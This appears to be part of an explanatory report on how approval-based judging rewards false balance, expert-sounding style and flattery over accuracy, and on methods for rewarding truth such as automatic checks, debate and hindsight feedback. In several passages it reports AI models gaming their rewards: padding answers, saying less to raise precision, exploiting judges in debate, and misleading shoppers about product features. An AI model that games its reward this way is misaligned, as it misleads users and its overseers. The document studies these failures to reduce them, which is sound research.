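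In three experiments published as *When fairness is flawed* (2021), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them. The effect was the same whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University (2022) reports that reminding readers of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to those who denied it. This suggests that an answer can mention a minority view without misleading people, as long as it also reports how few experts hold it.

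News coverage still shows false balance. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, finds it in reports on the September 2025 announcement linking the drug to autism. The reports presented the US President's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### Rating answers by approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose equal approval as the definition of a neutral answer on a contested political issue. They first rule out any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Of these, the neutral answer is the one whose approval from the two sides is closest to equal, a standard they call maximum equal approval.

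They tested this on 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes, chosen because views on them depend on values. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, and the questions ranged from neutral to highly charged. Each question had eight answers. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and models from Google, xAI and Meta. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended without taking a side.

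The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval, measured as agreement with that statement from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer from GPT-5.4 | More conservative side | More liberal side |
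|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer was neutral on more than three. Giving both sides an equal hearing was therefore a fairly reliable way to get equal approval, and it lowered each side's approval by only about six points. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side as well as their own.

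These averages also suggest when training on approval would favour two-sided answers. If the judges were evenly split, the two-sided answer would average 0.685 and either one-sided answer 0.61. A one-sided answer would average more than the two-sided one only if more than about 78% of the judges shared its view.

#### What readers complained about

Stray and colleagues asked participants what they liked or disliked, and had a language model sort the comments. Participants strongly disliked about 8% of the answers. These are the shares of comments on those answers that made each complaint:

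| Complaint | Ordinary replies | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Even balanced answers drew more than four times as many complaints of one-sidedness as of false balance. A developer who trained a model to avoid complaints would mostly teach it to present both sides.

The researchers chose issues on which both sides deserve a hearing, so this doesn't show that readers overlook false balance on questions of fact. Some complaints of false balance may not have concerned evidence. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin", and called supporters of vouchers simply wrong. Many people who found the balanced answers one-sided, despite the equal paragraphs, may just have disliked reading the other side's case. People with strong views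 tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

Participants were also poor at separating fairness from agreement. They rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with a difference of at most 2%, so it seems that people notice one-sidedness most when their own side is left out.

The same may be true of accuracy. When participants liked an answer, 26% of their comments on one-sided answers praised accuracy, compared with 13% on balanced ones. Yet GPT-5.4 had made each balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided ones, so their claims were much the same. People may have called an answer accurate because they agreed with it, or those who liked a balanced answer may have written about its balance instead. Earlier research on news, cited in the paper, found that readers' ratings of accuracy,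 fairness and completeness largely rise and fall together. Asking judges to rate accuracy separately may therefore add little if they can't check the facts.

### More caveats for one side

An answer can also give two sides equal space but add more caveats to one. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) looked for this in texts by 11 language models in 16 languages. The models wrote articles, editorials and reports for and against a position on each of 14 topics. An AI judge rated how much hedging each text contained, from 1 (no caveats or opposing arguments) to 5.

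The models hedged more when arguing against a position than for it, by an average of 0.43 points. The gap was in the same direction for every model and every language. Across languages it ranged from 0.18 to 0.71, with English and German near the top of that range and Swahili and Japanese near the bottom.

In a separate comparison, the AI judge found that the models had helped one side more than the other in 14.5% of pairs, nearly always the side in favour. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs. The overall rate depends heavily on the judge. On a smaller sample, a different AI judge called fewer than 3% of pairs uneven, but it agreed on which topics were most uneven and which side got more help.

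The side "against" opposes environmental policies on one topic and security measures on another, so the hedging gap isn't a general lean to the left or right.

The extra caveats break the rule of equal hearing, but not necessarily the rule of due weight. The case against a climate policy should carry more caveats if it rests on weaker factual claims, and Amayuelas and colleagues didn't check the claims. But the evidence about climate change is the same in Swahili as in English, so differences between languages must come from something else, such as the translated prompts, the models' training or the AI judge. The study doesn't show whether training on human preferences plays any part.

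### When balance is the accurate answer

Models have good reason to be even-handed on many questions. Evidence can't settle a dispute over values, so a model that takes a side puts its own preference, or its developer's, in place of the user's. Stray and colleagues point to experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any intent to persuade. A small lean matters more when millions of people consult the same model. If each side ends up with its own model, they lose a source that both trust.

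None of this requires a model to avoid influencing anyone. As the same researchers acknowledge, a model that never changed a user's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to change it.

Balance is also accurate when the evidence is mixed, or when nobody has a reason to trust one expert over another. Terzian imagines finding an unsigned painting among a late grandmother's belongings. One art historian attributes it to a famous painter and an equally qualified colleague disagrees, so it is sensible to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment would be a mistake if one of them had used a method that almost all art historians reject. Readers of a report that quoted both without mentioning this would have no way to know that one opinion deserved less weight.

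The defence therefore covers values, mixed evidence and real disagreement among comparable experts, but not factual questions with lopsided evidence, however many people dispute the answer. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer could include positions according to how many people hold them. With room for five positions, any like-minded fifth of the population would have its view included. That may be a fair rule for abortion, but for vaccines it would let in a false claim if enough people believed it.

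Proponents of equal approval accept that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect equal approval to push models towards accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They leave this question to future work. The climate experiments give some reason to doubt it, since readers who don't know how far scientists agree can't object when an article understates that agreement.

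Some engineering methods also require separating open questions from settled ones. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for models that answer from search results. It protects against someone flooding those results with true but one-sided material. The filter passes on two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and the researchers count it as working when the answers, taken together, lean neither way. They tested it on 210 controversial questions with no single accepted answer, where this is a sensible goal. For the vaccine question, the same quota would supply two documents asserting a link with autism and two denying it, and an answer in the middle would count as a success.

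Most political questions mix facts with values, and a good answer has to treat the two differently. If a user asks whether the government should tax carbon, the reply can state that human emissions are warming the planet, give a range for what a tax might achieve, and set out both sides on who should bear the cost. Some users who reject the claim about emissions will call the reply biased. A judge who doesn't know the science may prefer a reply that also presents two sides on whether emissions are warming the planet.

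## Professional manner: when expert style is taken for accuracy

A judge who can't check an answer can still see whether it looks like an expert wrote it. Doctors, lawyers and engineers write in recognisable styles, and people reasonably trust a text more when it is written in one of them. A language model can reproduce all the features of such a style while making a false statement.

### Why expert style is a cue

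Five features make an answer look professional, and each of them often goes with real knowledge:

- Technical terms: people usually learn a field's vocabulary along with its facts.
- Lists and headings: to divide a subject into sensible parts, a writer has to know what the parts are.
- Length: someone who knows more has more to say.
- Broad coverage: an expert knows which side issues affect the answer, such as the other medicines a patient takes.
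- A composed tone: people who have answered a question many times seldom sound flustered by it.

Stylistic cues such as correct technical terms help people judge each other's expertise because they are hard to fake without knowing the subject. Suppose half the people who answer medical questions on a forum know the subject, and 80% of those who know the subject use technical terms correctly, compared with 20% of the rest. An answer with correct technical terms then has an 80% chance of coming from someone who knows the subject.

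Now suppose a language model gets half of the same questions right and uses technical terms in 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. An answer with technical terms is right 50% of the time, so a reader can't use the terms to judge whether it is right. Adding them takes the model a few more words in either case. The same is true of headings, extra paragraphs, a longer list of considerations and a calm tone.

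Real models don't fit either case exactly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, complex language was at best a weak sign of accuracy, and an assertive tone was misleading.

### Answers rewritten to differ in one feature

Features of expert style appear together in ordinary answers, often alongside better content, so counting which answers win can't show how much each feature affects the result. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy, or vagueness, by which they meant touching on many points without going into any.

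They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were research questions about language processing, where a vague reply is plainly worse than a specific one.

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to take the feature out. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the first with the original answer, because rewriting can change other things too. In one of the paper's examples, the plain version says that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". The version with jargon says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI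 normalization", which tells most readers less.

Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority choice counted. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, the Skywork data. They also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs.

The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Their scores contradicted the human majority's preference in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

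The 89.5% is the most harmless of these results, though it looks like the worst. People chose the structured version about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models differed from people much more on length and jargon. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

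The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, slightly less than half, while people chose it in 20.9%. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of pairs. They differed on over half. So besides favouring jargon more often than people did, the models' choices gave no useful indication of which of these answers people would prefer.

#### Where the reward models matched people

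For sycophancy, by contrast, people and reward models both chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs. Developers who replace a fitted reward model with an AI judge, as many now do, may therefore reward flattery more than human judges would.

Although the reward models matched people's overall rate of favouring the agreeable version, they differed from the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. They often favoured the agreeable version where people rejected it, and vice versa.

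#### How firm the human verdicts were

Some of this disagreement comes from people being unsure. For length, the paper's agreement figures imply that all three judges picked the same version in only about 14 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner, so another three people might have reversed many of the 89 verdicts. For vagueness, all three judges agreed more often, on more than half the pairs. But the questions needed specialist knowledge, so those three judges were the researchers, who knew what the study was testing.

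The rewrites didn't isolate the features perfectly either. GPT-4o was told to lengthen answers and "change *nothing* else", but the paper's example of a longer answer adds new information, that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. The paper's example of a vague answer is also a series of labelled points, so a reward model could have scored it higher for its structure.

### From a slight tendency to a fixed preference

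Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the amount of each feature in a response and whether the response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of these features, while the reward models were more likely to choose it.

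The researchers looked for the source of this preference in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4%. The advantage for jargon is very slight, but fitting a reward model can enlarge it in two ways.

A reward model that learns a slight majority preference can turn it into a consistent one. Winning 54.4% of the time corresponds to a lead of 0.18 in the scores, and if nothing else separates two answers, even that small lead puts the one with jargon first every time. The four reward models favored jargon much less consistently than that, so other differences between the answers must also have affected their scores.

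The bias can also come from what usually accompanies technical vocabulary. An answer full of technical terms may win because it is more precise, or because the question was technical and the other answer missed the point. If the reward model learns to attribute part of the win to the vocabulary, it will still score an answer higher when GPT-4o adds only jargon to it. People shown both versions notice that the jargon adds nothing, and they choose the plain one about four times in five.

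This is imitation error, not judge error, because neither answer in these pairs was meant to be more correct than the other. But the two errors can add up when judges can't tell that a professional-looking answer is wrong. They reward its style by picking it, and the reward model may then exaggerate that preference.

The people in the experiment had not labelled the training data, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, or between two kinds of question. That seems a real possibility for jargon, which people preferred in slightly more than half of comparisons in the training data but only a fifth in the experiment. It is less likely for length, vagueness and sycophancy, whose correlation with human choices was about the same in both.

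### Training on reversed pairs

The researchers tried to repair the reward models with new training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. A reward model that favors jargon will tend to rank such a pair wrongly, and training on the pair then weakens that preference. Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs were enough for each feature.

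The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The gap between how often they and people chose the decorated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | Choosing the version with more of it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval |
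|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, and the other three changes could easily be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight worsening on sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, because the reward models had started at or below the human rate on both and the new pairs pushed them even lower.

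After the repair, the reward models chose the longer version much less often, but their agreement with people hardly improved. The training seems to have lowered their scores for long answers in general, without teaching them which ones people find too long.

Before the repair, the reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time. The repair removed much of that habit and left their average score on the original RewardBench essentially unchanged. It did no visible damage, but the benchmark also failed to register the improvement, so a developer who relied on the score would have had no reason to look for the fault.

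Chen and colleagues try to prevent the fault instead of training it away afterwards. Their AI judge first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then writes its grading criteria from the material differences alone. To prepare the training examples, the researchers hid the full answers from the model that wrote the criteria, so that it couldn't tailor them to an answer it already preferred.

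Their 8-billion-parameter judge scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 67.7% for ArmoRM, an older reward model of the same size. On RewardBench, however, ArmoRM scores higher, with 90.4% against the judge's 86.1%.

### How public rankings correct for style

Style also affects the public rankings that compare language models by users' votes, and developers have a commercial reason to exploit this. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) disclosed that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer.

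The site had begun to correct its ranking for style the year before. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B + sum of weight × style difference)

The style differences are in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. The method estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate the effects of strength and style because each model's answers vary in style. If model A beats model B mainly when A's answer is longer, the method attributes the advantage to length rather than to A.

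Length mattered most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and LMArena (2025) found that the style weights had stayed fairly stable over time.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports results from a different group of voters, more than half of whom hold an advanced or professional degree. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time changed the rank of 10 of the 13 models, though none moved more than three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and Claude Opus 4 without extended reasoning rose from sixth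 to third.

These voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, which would make slowness another cue of expertise. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's voting site, warns by contrast that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable.

#### Bias or a sign of quality

The most recent analysis of the French site's votes, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's rating and its use of bold text, lists and headings, which fell to 0.46 after style correction. The change in a model's rating depended almost entirely on how much formatting it used (a correlation of −0.98), which confirms that the correction works as its designers intended.

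Correcting the ranking for formatting doesn't necessarily make it fairer. The correction removes a bias if voters are taken in by formatting, but better models may also organise their answers more clearly, and then it removes part of what makes them better. *What Wins a Vote?* concludes that the votes can't show how much each effect contributes. Li and colleagues had the same worry about length, because explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

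Arena's practice varies with the task. In August 2025 it went back to the uncorrected formula for ranking models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena's public dataset now includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction.

### A polished answer with the wrong dose

Suppose a man newly diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis asks how often to take the methotrexate tablets his doctor has prescribed. People with this condition take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it every day by mistake.

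If a patient asks how often to take his methotrexate tablets, a plain answer is, "Once a week, on the same day each week." A polished answer has headings for how the drug works, dosage and monitoring. It correctly explains that methotrexate interferes with folate, lists the right blood tests and gives sensible advice about alcohol, but it wrongly gives the dosage as once a day.

Judges who know how often people take methotrexate will reject the polished answer. The Skywork comparisons give a rough idea of how the other judges might vote. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time, a lead of 0.64, and jargon had a lead of 0.18. If these leads simply add, the polished answer leads by 0.82 and wins about 69% of the other judges' votes. The plain answer then wins overall only if more than about 28% of all judges know the schedule. A panel of pharmacists would easily exceed that share, but a panel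 of crowdworkers probably wouldn't.

That 69% is only an illustration. Structure and jargon often occur together, so adding their leads counts some of the effect twice, and the sum leaves out length, breadth and tone. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also disliked jargon when it was the only difference, so ordinary people may be harder to impress than the training data suggests. The reward model would still be at risk, because it scored jargon more favorably than those judges did.

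If the polished answer instead says once a week and the plain one says once a day, style favours the correct answer, and a reward model that has learned nothing about methotrexate will rank the pair correctly. A tester who used only this version would conclude that the model had learned the dose. Testing both versions exposes the problem, because a model that ranks answers by style will pick the polished one each time, even when its dose is wrong.

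Training on reversed pairs would shrink the lead of 0.82, perhaps to nothing. A reward model that hadn't learned the schedule would then score the two answers about equally, which is better than scoring the dangerous one higher. But if the training overcorrected, the model would score plain answers higher, including the one in the swapped pair that says to take the tablets every day.

The style correction in a public ranking wouldn't catch the error either. A vote for the polished answer would still count as a win for its model, but would earn somewhat less credit because the formula already expects well-formatted answers to win more often. A plain answer with the wrong dose would lose nothing for the mistake unless a voter noticed it. To get both versions of the pair right, a judge or reward model must have learned how often people take methotrexate, or look it up.

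## Ways to reward truth rather than approval

A reward can favour the correct methotrexate schedule only if that schedule affects the score. It might do so through an automatic check, a judge who knows the answer or can look it up, or what later happens to the patient. Developers have tried all three, as well as correcting a biased score directly and having AI judges apply written principles. Some of these approaches reduce judges' errors and others don't use human judges, but each works only on certain kinds of question.

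### Automatic checks

A reward can come from running a program's tests or from proof-checking software, instead of from a judge or a model that imitates one. This removes both judge error and imitation error, but an output can still pass the check without doing what the user wanted. Proof-checking software confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so Wen and colleagues' programming model could be rewarded for programs that failed harder tests.

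A check on the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this encourages models to guess an answer and then test whether it fits, because a guess may earn the reward and giving up never does. The paper does not test this conjecture by training models both ways.

#### Credit for "I don't know"

For a factual question with a known answer, a developer can score a reply +1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave "I don't know" a score of 0 instead. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect

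p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from answering, which is better than 0 only if p is above 50%. In general, if "I don't know" earns a, the model should answer when p is above (1 + a)/2. The threshold is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = 0.5.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied search results with each question. The table shows how the model did on the test questions, in per cent.

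| Score for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the score for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only about 1 point. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by less than 4 points and correct ones by 6. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts "I don't know" as 0. Someone who valued an honest "I don't know" at half a correct answer would prefer the model trained with 0.5, by about 52 points to 49.

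The benefit carried over to three question sets not used for training. Averaged over all four sets, the model trained with a score of 0 was right 44.4% of the time and wrong 18.8%. A version trained with RLHF was right almost as often, at 42.9%, but wrong 49.6% of the time. Rewarding truth therefore worked much better than rewarding approval here, mostly because the model admitted ignorance instead of giving wrong answers.

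#### Long answers, and how saying less can pass

A long answer, such as a biography, has no single correct version to check against. The usual method splits the answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

A model can raise its precision by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, it is

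F / (T + 1) + w₁ × log(1 + F) + w₂ × (1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that the developer chooses. Suppose one answer makes 9 claims, all correct, and another makes 50, of which 45 are correct. The precision term gives the short answer 9/10 = 0.90 and the long one 45/51 = 0.88, so the answer with a fifth as many facts scores higher. The second term rewards detail. With w₁ = 0.1, it adds 0.23 to the short answer and 0.38 to the long one, which puts the long one ahead.

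Rewarding detail also lets a model score well by adding true but irrelevant statements. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to discourage this. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged which answers were better overall.

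| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and AI judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest precision and the most supported claims gave the least useful answers. Adding the AI judge fixed this but also brought back a rating of overall quality, which a confident tone or neat headings could influence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar compromise, adding a preference reward model's score to keep answers readable.

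Independent tests have not reproduced these gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with this reward and with four other factuality methods. Apart from one very small improvement and one misleading one, none of the five did significantly better than the untrained model. The misleading one came from FAITH, which had the highest precision on biographies (37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model) because it answered in only a few words. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 before training.

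These results don't refute the original ones, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and gave the three-part reward about a tenth of the published training. But they did find problems with the check. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its results. Where the two agreed, the check was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It counts a true claim as false if the search results don't support it, so training on this check would also discourage true statements about poorly documented subjects. Using only the person's Wikipedia article as evidence, instead of the web, lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers.

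A check against sources can also reward copying from them, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out. It also doesn't detect omissions. The son who told his mother to cough during a heart attack could get a reply in which every claim is supported but nothing corrects his mistake. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) proposes adding a list of the information that a good answer to each question should contain. The list would expose the omission, provided its writer knew to include the correction.

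Automatic checks work when a question has a known answer, a computer can test the response, or the subject is well documented. They don't work for forecasts, open research questions or advice that depends on unrecorded facts about someone's life. They also don't measure emphasis. A check can confirm that some parents believe the measles vaccine causes autism, but it can't show that an answer gives this belief too much weight.

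### Judges with better evidence

If no automatic check exists, a developer can give judges more time, hire experts or supply search results. These measures reduce only the judges' errors. The developer still has to fit a reward model to the better verdicts, and the rerun of the reading experiment with full stories suggests that the model may need the same evidence as the judges.

Jain and colleagues got their best results by dividing the work between an AI fact-checker and human judges. The fact-checker decided the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, and the judges decided the other 280 by majority vote. Accuracy over all the sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. It rose to 91.3% when the judges also saw the search results and quoted evidence that the fact-checker had found.

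The published figures imply that the combined system still made about 167 errors. Roughly 125 were on sentences where the fact-checker was confident and no person checked. Better human judges can't reduce those errors unless the developer also sends them some of those sentences. In the later round, when practised judges no longer gained from the evidence, the combination with unaided judges reached 90.3%.

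AI-written critiques have a mixed record too. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out faults in other models' answers, outperformed individual people. But people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

#### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

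*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate. About half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

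The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not that statement was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

Part of the gain from debate may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and a group that was partly guessing and started at 41% would tend to drift back towards 50% on a second try even without debate. Chance could also explain the gap between the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%. But two further groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, though neither rise was significant alone. Pooling the three groups gives an increase from 48% to 59%, so debate probably helps by a moderate amount.

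Judges were right more often when they felt sure. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A developer could train a reward model on those judgments alone, although this would probably remove many of the hardest comparisons from its training data.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Google's small Gemma 3 model from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate with people, showing them an AI-written case for a sentence's accuracy next to a case against it. People did no better with the debate than without help, and did worse than people who saw only the evidence.

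Developers can also use debate during training, where AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. Kenton and colleagues found that with a trained critic, a model took longer to start exploiting its judge. Carro and colleagues cite another study in which training with debate raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate also needs at least one side to know, or be able to find, the decisive fact, because two models that share a misconception about a drug, for example, won't dispute it.

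### Judging an answer after its consequences

Judges often rate advice by how well they expect it to turn out, and the advice itself can inflate that expectation. The method in *RLHS* removes this influence by collecting feedback only after the judge learns the outcome. Like methods that help judges, it reduces judge error but not imitation error.

The main experiment concerned online shopping. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't. The customer gets 0 points for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For buying a suitable product, the customer gets the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 gets 0.8.

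Waiting for real purchases would have been slow, so the researchers had a larger Llama model play the customer, simulate the result of each purchase and compare pairs of conversations. It made the comparison straight after the conversations for ordinary RLHF, but for the hindsight version it was first given information on whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained a small Llama model each way on 10,000 comparisons and then tested both models with 200 people.

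| Average for human participants | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Points from the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why approval was a poor guide. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two models almost equally, though one had led many people to buy the wrong product. In one example from the paper, none of the three products had 8K resolution. The model trained on ordinary feedback said two of them did, while the hindsight model said none did.

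These conditions were unusually favourable because each buyer learned a single fact that showed whether the chatbot had misled them. But people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalised. Advice about medicine or careers may take years to prove right or wrong, and other causes can hide its effect.

Simulating the outcome saves time, but the simulator must have the relevant facts. In the shop, it could get them from a product list. If a simulator were built on the false assumption that ibuprofen never interferes with blood pressure tablets, it would show the woman with the headache doing well after bad advice. The researchers reply that a chatbot can't make such errors worse by persuasion, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. Hindsight can therefore remove the reward for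 creating false hope even when the simulator is imperfect, though it can't correct the simulator's factual errors.

### Subtracting a known bias

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and penalise a known bias during training, instead of collecting better judgments. Training the reward model on reversed pairs had a similar aim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with users' mistakes more often.

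When a prompt contains a mistake, some of the base model's answers agree with it and others correct it. The average of exp(β × reward) is m₁ over the agreeing answers and m₀ over the corrections (M₁ and M₀ in the covariance formula). Ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Now subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), which gives

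trained odds of agreement = base odds × (m₁ / m₀) × exp(−βλ)

Agreement doesn't increase as long as (m₁ / m₀) × exp(−βλ) is at most 1. Taking logarithms, λ must be at least (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀). If m₁ is smaller than m₀, this number is negative, which means that training already reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

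Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty stops the model from agreeing with the mistake more often than the base model does, while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty changes only the balance between agreeing answers and corrections, so training still favours the corrections with the highest reward.

In the earlier example, 20% of the base model's answers agreed with the mistake, and each earned one more unit of reward than a correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^β, and its logarithm is β, so λ is 1 for every β. The penalty cancels the extra unit, so agreement stays at 20%. Without the penalty, it would rise to 65% at β = 2.

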